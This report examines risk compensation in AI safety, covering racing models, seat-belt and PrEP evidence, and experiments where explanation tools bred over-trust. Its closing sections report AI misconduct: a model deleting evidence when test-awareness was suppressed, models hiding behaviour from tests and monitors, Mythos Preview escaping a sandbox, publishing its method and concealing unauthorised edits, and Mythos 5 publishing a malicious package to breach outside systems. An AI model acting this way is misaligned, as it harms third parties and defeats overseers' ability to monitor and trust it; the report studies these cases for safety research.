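When a developer has rivals, holding back no longer secures what it would otherwise keep, which Trammell calls k. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms may keep racing to build general AI even when its expected value has turned negative. Each firm reasons that a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt it anyway, so it may as well try to win. Firms in that position are already taking most of the risks open to them, which is bad for everyone but leaves them little room to offset a safety gain by taking more risk.

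Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of the cases in between, built by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each firm trades safety against performance. A breakthrough in alignment makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets firms build riskier systems to beat their rivals, and this competition can cancel the entire safety gain. Firms already at a performance boundary, where doing better is prohibitively expensive, cannot trade the gain for more performance, so every improvement makes them safer. A small safety improvement may therefore do the most good among firms that care little about safety, and may encourage recklessness among firms that care somewhat.

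Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical than Trammell that total risk can end up higher than before. In its model, this happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The announcement calls this highly unlikely in practice. Trammell, who uses an exponential curve, also assumes that the improvement works at every level of performance. Much therefore depends on whether a given technique keeps working on far more powerful systems. A technique that helps only with today's models gives a developer little reason to leap ahead.

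Gan models a race among three companies, using illustrative numbers. Each company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A company that reaches very advanced AI earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three. In the baseline, each company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario rather than estimating it. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies did not react, the chance would fall to 63%. In the model, however, they raise the share for capability research to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

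The companies in that race offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risk, in some cases because they cannot speed up any further. When safety research becomes twice as productive, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. They also raise the share to 95% when safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because a month of delay then adds less safety. Since a company may race harder after either change, an observer who sees it speed up cannot infer that a better tool was the cause.

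A safety gain can also end restraint altogether. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose capabilities can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while a safety threshold advances at a speed g. As long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, in the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ and ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The two firms can keep pace with the threshold permanently only if

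λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, only if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When λ, the rate of disaster while firms run ahead of the threshold, is 1.2, the firms can move along the threshold together in complete safety, and racing is not an equilibrium. Now suppose a new safeguard cuts λ by two-thirds, to 0.4. The firms can no longer sustain permanent restraint, because either would do better by racing. While they race, disaster has a 33% chance of striking in each unit of time.

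Raising the threshold faster has the opposite effect. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and even with λ at 0.4 the firms can sustain restraint but not racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds more generally, because a faster-rising threshold reduces what a firm gains by exceeding it. In the model, tools that raise the level of capability people can handle safely are therefore better than tools that only soften the consequences of exceeding it.

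Cheaper resources raise a similar problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that higher performance makes a system harder to make safe. In their model the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), with performance p proportional to Xₚ^β,

where Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing power a firm spends on safety and on performance. (Their α and β are unrelated to the profit rates above.) If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at one half and θ at 2, that factor is 0.71. Two identical firms therefore become more dangerous when computing gets cheaper, even though each can afford more safety.

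Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful firm often lowers overall safety when that firm is only somewhat more careful than its rival. A very large subsidy to one firm does raise safety, because it puts the firm so far ahead that it can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety.

All these models assume that firms respond to the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compared how the risk level, people's own attitudes to risk, and their position in a two-player race influenced their choice between safe and unsafe development. The main result was that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave in the same way, a tool that lowers the danger may change their choices less than a rival's lead does.

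### How often people compensate outside AI

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Sam Peltzman, in *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), compared actual deaths with a statistical projection of what they would have been without the rules, and found no overall reduction. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit by driving more dangerously.

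Later studies mostly contradict Peltzman's finding. *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* attributes that finding to unsuitable death rates and proxy measures, and concludes that the rules reduced deaths once the model accounts for whether cars or motorcycles were involved. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no compensation.

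All these studies depend heavily on a projection of what would have happened without the rules, which is a weakness because a national death rate changes for many reasons. Seat belt laws offer a better comparison, because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined those dates with data on how many people in each state wore belts. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since a driver's belt doesn't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. The laws were associated with 4–6% fewer deaths among people in cars between 1983 and 1997. Belts saved fewer lives than the US road safety agency had estimated, but an optimistic estimate could explain that as easily as worse driving could.

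*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the result, added 22 years of data, and used newer methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. In the updated estimates, laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths.

In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau collected the latest systematic reviews of protective measures suspected of leading people to take more risks. The review of bicycle helmets found "little to no support" for the idea that wearing one is associated with riskier behaviour. A review of 20 studies of the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, found no link with risky sexual behaviour, and vaccinated people were if anything more careful.

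For PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection, there are randomised trials. If people who took it gave up condoms, they should have caught more of the infections that it does not prevent. Combining the trials gave these risks relative to people without the drug:

| Infection | Trials | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 4 | 1.08 | 0.98–1.18 |
| Gonorrhoea | 5 | 1.07 | 0.82–1.39 |
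| Chlamydia | 5 | 0.97 | 0.80–1.18 |
| Any of several bacterial infections | 2 | 1.14 | 0.97–1.34 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the last row does not rule out an increase of a third. Placebo-controlled trials can also miss compensation. If participants do not know whether they are taking the drug, both groups have the same reason to feel protected, so their behaviour should not differ even if compensation is common among people who know they are taking it. A review of observational studies of PrEP did report compensation. Mantzari and colleagues note that such studies are more prone to bias, which may explain the finding, but so may the fact that people in everyday care know what they are taking.

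Trials of face masks avoid that difficulty because people know whether they are wearing one. Six such trials, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, recorded hand washing. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them, and in two, mask wearers reported washing their hands more. The researchers designed the trials to study infection rather than risk compensation, and none measured whether people kept their distance.

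Mantzari and colleagues conclude that compensation cannot be detected across whole populations, and that belief in it does more harm than compensation itself because it delays useful measures. The first claim fits most of their evidence, though they describe driving as still contested. Trammell thinks it would be wrong to infer that people never compensate, since drivers would obviously take more care if seat belts were illegal and a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest. He suggests that studies may miss the effect because it builds up slowly, as governments raise speed limits and drivers notice fewer injuries among their friends.

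### What carries over to companies

An ordinary driver who speeds saves a few minutes and bears much of the added danger. A company that releases a stronger AI model may win a market, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no part of the company. Motor racing resembles AI development more closely than ordinary driving does, because a little more speed can decide who wins. According to Trammell, the evidence for a large compensation effect is apparently especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. This is a reason not to take much comfort about AI from the evidence on seat belts and bicycle helmets.

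Companies also do deliberately what drivers do by feel. One old version of the theory holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it. That is doubtful as psychology, but it accurately describes a company whose policy is to release the most capable model that meets a fixed safety standard. If the standard is a 95% chance of survival, then in Trammell's model the company chooses

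C = S × ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 × S.

Under this policy, capability doubles whenever safety work doubles, so survival stays at 95% by design and better tools do not reduce the danger. The policy may still be a good one, and it is far safer than the choice of the unrestricted developer, who accepts a 61% chance of survival at S = 2. But if the company overestimates S by a factor of two, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% instead of 5%.

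Compensation should be close to nil for a company that was going to release its most powerful model anyway, either because it was indifferent to the risk or because competition forced it to. The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that this may describe much of the industry today. Companies that hold back a little, as in Gan's race, can be expected to give up part of a safety gain. A company would lose more than the whole gain only if it was holding back a great deal, had much to lose, and had a tool that made far more powerful systems look acceptable. An example would be a company that kept a dangerous model in the laboratory and then found a technique that seemed to make it safe. No study has measured compensation among AI companies. Trammell suggests that training on human feedback may have made some of them comfortable releasing more capable models, but this is a conjecture.

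A new safety technique gives some protection until capability catches up, though a company that releases several models a year can catch up sooner than a nation of drivers. Improving safety and limiting capability together would give firmer protection, and Trammell mentions this as a policy worth pursuing. Gan's figures suggest how much the limit could contribute. When all three companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety but remain free to race, the chance of catastrophe is 54%, compared with 4% when they also follow a common rule on the pace of research.

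## Do explanation tools make people trust and deploy faulty models?

A tool can falsely reassure people only if they believe its results. Researchers have studied that belief mostly with explanation tools, which show people why a model gave an output. Some tools chart the inputs that mattered most, and language models can write out reasons for their own answers. In many of the experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output, even when it was wrong. None of the experiments shows that explanations lead people to deploy faulty models, because the only one that covered deployment had no comparison group without a tool.

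### What data scientists missed

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a task that used US census data and a model predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists at a large technology company examined the model with one of two popular tools. One was a generalised additive model, which is simple enough for people to plot each input's contribution separately. The other, SHAP, works on more complex models and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

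For one of the problems, the researchers changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed. Another saw the jump and was unsure of the reason, but decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Only one participant spotted that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

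Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled explanations, with the labels swapped so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, especially among users of the additive model. But it did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness above neutral. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on its axis meant, and about half had no idea.

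More experienced respondents, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. The tendency was modest, with a correlation of −0.27 between experience and confidence in the model, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the jump in the age chart, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in scrambled explanations.

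The study is good evidence of over-trust, since people were much surer of their understanding than their answers justified. It can't show that the tools made anyone more willing to deploy the model, because without a tool, the same people might have missed at least as many problems and given equally high ratings. Some respondents based their ratings on the model's performance figures, which scrambling did not change. The ratings also had no consequences, unlike a decision to release a product.

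### Comparisons with people who had no explanation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Because everyone received the same predictions, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

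To see whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected its prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

Both of these experiments also included a group with no model, and asked people to price an unusual real apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose sale price the researchers knew. People without a model came closer to that price than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who did not. The model was still worth having overall, because it considerably improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, though seeing the formula did not improve those estimates further.

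The effect of transparency was easy to remove. It disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had overlooked the odd layout because the details of the formula overloaded them.

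Explanations have mostly done little to help doctors judge cases in their own field, but they have not clearly made those judgments worse. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician judged two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a sound model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. When the model was biased, the maps highlighted irrelevant features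 such as bone density.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps. Healthcare Dive reports that adding them reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

In this experiment, the biased model caused the harm and the heat maps failed to prevent it. But heat maps could still do harm if they led a hospital to adopt the model. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. If a hospital accepted a model only because its doctors would be able to check the heat maps, those doctors would otherwise have worked alone. On these figures, doctors working alone would be about 9 points more accurate than doctors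 using the biased model with heat maps. If the same model gave sound predictions for some patients and biased ones for others, it would lower average accuracy once more than about a third were biased.

Other studies of doctors found that explanations added little to the effect of the AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI suggestions changed the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed, but adding explanations did not increase the effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were bore no relation to whether the explanations had influenced them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. With explanations as well, it reached 88.5%, which was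 not a significant further gain.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* had a similar result for accuracy. AI support raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations produced no significant further improvement, but it did increase the clinicians' trust and confidence. Confidence that rises without accuracy is a warning sign of false reassurance, but it isn't proof, because the AI was helping these clinicians on average and they may have trusted it too little without the explanations.

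### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer.

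| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The sources were real and relevant, and fake or poor ones might not have helped.

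Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and agreement with wrong answers by 4.6, which is worthwhile if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in release decisions they are not. Suppose an explanation tool changed a developer's release decisions by the same amounts, in the earlier example where releasing a good model is worth +10 and releasing a bad one −150. On average, the tool would gain 1.1 for each good model and lose 6.9 for each bad one, so it would do harm if more than about 14% of the models were bad. The quiz figures may not hold for release decisions, but the calculation shows how a tool that makes people more accurate on average can still make outcomes worse.

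Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested chains of thought, which developers also read as an inspection tool. Five groups of 25 people, all high school graduates, judged answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. These acceptance rates follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports:

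| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, chains of thought and one-sided arguments both made people much more willing to accept right answers and only slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. People who saw only the answer had the lowest accuracy. These results are less damning than the paper's conclusion that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points in the last column could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that reading the full chain of thought helped people reject wrong answers. Seeing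 arguments on both sides may have helped, and this would be easy to try with audit reports.

Results vary a good deal between tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, whereas Kim's participants had to look elsewhere to check whether a stated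 fact was true.

People also do better when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on news claims, with two documents containing the evidence in the same window. People used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. These differences were not significant. But explanations did reduce checking. Without one, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups.

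### Why explanations persuade

One proposed mechanism is that people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found even explanations with little content compelling. Readers who lack the time or knowledge to assess an explanation rely on cues such as fluency, and language models write fluently. Similarly, one participant in Kim's study found answers without explanations "too hard to trust". A data scientist in Kaur's study reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right, and another trusted a tool more because its charts seemed transparent.

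A bad explanation doesn't always reassure people as much as a good one. Some of the explanations in Kim's experiment contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave figures that made it about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this fault, so the difference may partly reflect the questions involved. But Kaur's scrambled charts also made people less confident in the model. People seem to use an explanation's content when they can recognise a flaw in it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have trouble recognising flaws because they must understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model.

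The apartment experiments suggest another cause, distraction by too much detail. Greater trust does not easily explain why people who saw the formula missed the large mistake, because on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who didn't see it. Distraction would also explain why a simple warning helped.

People can also check less when an AI explains its answer. When the AI was wrong, 65.3% of Kim's participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it gave an explanation. Warren's participants opened fewer documents when they were given explanations, but they were no more likely to accept wrong verdicts, perhaps because most still read some of the evidence. A company that dropped an independent test after reading a convincing account of its model's inner workings could fare much worse.

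### Would specialists at an AI company do the same?

Specialists who read probes and audits have advantages that most of these participants lacked. They may know how often a tool fails, and they can spend weeks on a model and run new tests when something looks odd. Experts can also use a transparent model to find its flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were looking for a weakness in theirs, and they saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to design the apartments on which their lay participants, distracted by the same information, went wrong.

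The tool's purpose also matters. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations intended to win users' trust from developers' attempts to understand how a model works. Most of the experiments concern people deciding whether to accept an individual answer, while probes and audits are closer to the developers' task. Unlike a probe's score, a chain of thought or an AI-written audit report contains arguments that might persuade its reader. But developers usually give chains of thought to another language model to read, and none of these experiments measured how easily such a monitor is fooled.

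But expertise did not reliably keep Kaur's data scientists from over-trusting the tools, which they were using for roughly their intended purpose. Specialists at AI companies also face a harder problem than most of the participants did. Explanations helped most on the LSAT questions, where people could check the reasoning for themselves. A developer looking for hidden dispositions usually has no independent way to check a result that finds none, much like Kim's participants when they had an explanation but no sources. Specialists probably still over-trust such tools, though less than laypeople do.

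Testing this would require an experiment on release decisions themselves. Researchers could give safety teams a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, let a random half of the teams use an explanation tool, and compare how many faulty models each half chose to release.

Such an experiment should include executives as well as specialists, since whoever approves a release may see only a summary of the tests. Huang and Hooker describe how a summary of an insurance pricing model could mislead a company's board. A common chart shows how a model's predictions vary with a customer's age by substituting each age into every customer's record and averaging the results. This creates impossible customers, such as young people with decades of driving experience. With a co-author, they showed that someone can alter a model's behaviour on these impossible cases until the chart shows no effect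 of age, while the predictions for real customers hardly change. They tested models rather than people, so they did not measure how often such a chart would reassure a board. They recommend that companies check the model's decisions on groups of real customers. Specialists could run this check, but directors would need more than the chart to do so.

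## Have reassuring checks misled AI companies about their own models?

By AI companies' own accounts, tests have several times since 2025 made a model with a serious fault look sound. There is fair evidence in only one case, an update to ChatGPT, that the good result led the company to make a riskier release than it otherwise would have. A second case, Anthropic's choice between two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5, is arguable.

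### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover things like mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and tracks their ratings and usage, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

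OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people disliked how it felt. OpenAI launched the update and cites positive signals from users as the reason. It might well have waited if the testers' impressions had been the only evidence, though it might also have launched out of routine, since it had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

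The A/B test was misleading as well as weak, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. User approval may also have helped cause the sycophancy. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that users approve of 90% of those and 70% of the rest. A good A/B result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%, so a company would be wrong to take it as reassurance about sycophancy.

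OpenAI limited the harm by watching what happened after launch. Within three days it had changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and it then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to block future launches based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for faults such as deception mostly to track progress, and rarely to stop a launch.

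### When a model recognises a test

A good score can also mislead when the model detects that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, rarely misbehaved in tests and often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

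Anthropic used activation steering to check whether recognising a test affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Its researchers found directions in the model's activations that were linked to recognising tests or fictional scenarios, and suppressed them while the model ran. In one scenario described in the system card, the model played a company's assistant that had been leaking proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose the leak, but a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the evidence unseen. The model normally refused emphatically. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested may have influenced the model without appearing in its text.

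The effect varied between tests. On 50 prompts that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to sabotage research, it always said it suspected a test and never misbehaved. Suppressing this awareness raised misbehaviour to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crime, the model said it suspected a test only 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved with or without the intervention. The intervention had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases making it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. Some of the improvement that Anthropic had measured during training therefore probably came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

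Steering of this kind is imprecise. It may have damaged the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing the ethics, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without being steered. The steering directions might also have represented both awareness of tests and ethical behaviour, though Anthropic thought this unlikely. In the automated audits, suppressing random features had less effect than suppressing the most influential awareness signals, which suggests that the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The result also does not imply that the model was scheming, because recognising a test might simply prompt it to follow its principles.

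One inspection tool had exposed a weakness in the results of others, but Anthropic still released the model and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. That was defensible on the evidence it had, because even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 usually did better than Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which people were already using, and otherwise did about as well. The underlying problem has grown since. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

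### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. In February 2026 it was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept it out of internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group examined it. The group ran about a dozen kinds of test, including an automated audit, tests of a version whose awareness of being tested was suppressed, and attempts to get the model to steal its own weights.

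The review found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It did find that the model sometimes made up steps it had not carried out, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version was asked to break out of a secured computer and message a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the version history. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs.

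Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. Automated audits have trouble imitating the long working sessions in which such incidents occur, and a one-day deadline encouraged the group to look for blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also very rare. Early versions covered up rule-breaking in fewer than one interaction in 100,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 interactions would have at least a 90% chance of including no cases.

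The review gave false reassurance, but probably did little harm. Under the old practice, staff would have had the model a day earlier with no review. The review could still have been harmful, because a company worried enough to invent it might have held the model back longer if it had no way to examine the model.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview proved so reliable that staff used it widely, often with more access to systems and less supervision than earlier models had. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far, yet puts the overall risk from it at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

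Of these accounts, this one comes closest to documenting risk compensation inside an AI company. It doesn't measure the effect, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable, and staff would have given it harder work for that reason alone. Despite the model's good alignment scores, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

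### Break-ins during hacking tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

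The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. To complete its exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The four cases show a gap in Anthropic's auditing of models other than Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. None of the cases involved Mythos Preview, so they do not show that Anthropic's April assessment of that model was wrong.

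Clean audits did not cause the break-ins either. The break-ins happened in the kind of tests that Anthropic runs before release, without the safeguards that protect its public models. The models could reach real targets because Anthropic had relied on the mistaken reassurance that the test environment was sealed.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also falsely reassuring. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had treated the internet as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

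Two experiments had changed Anthropic's view. In the first, Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. In the second, Anthropic restarted the run at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real more often, with the share of runs rising from about 11% to 88%. It still carried on with the plan in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before.

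The model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route when a line in the output stated outright that a host was live on the public internet. Its chain of thought therefore had some bearing on its conduct, but its claim to be in a simulation does not explain well why it had gone so far.

The same claim would also have misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor was much more accurate and flagged about 50%.

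In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually noted in its chain of thought that it had harmed a real target, and the monitor would probably have missed the case without that remark. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

### Choosing between two versions of Mythos 5

A disappointing test result might have kept Anthropic from choosing the version of Mythos 5 it released. The company had trained two versions. The first included exercises meant to teach restraint, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second left these exercises out and also penalised unnecessary questions to users. Anthropic was unsure of the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

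Anthropic's alignment tests showed the second version doing slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs, and the scores were generally comparable to Mythos Preview's. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

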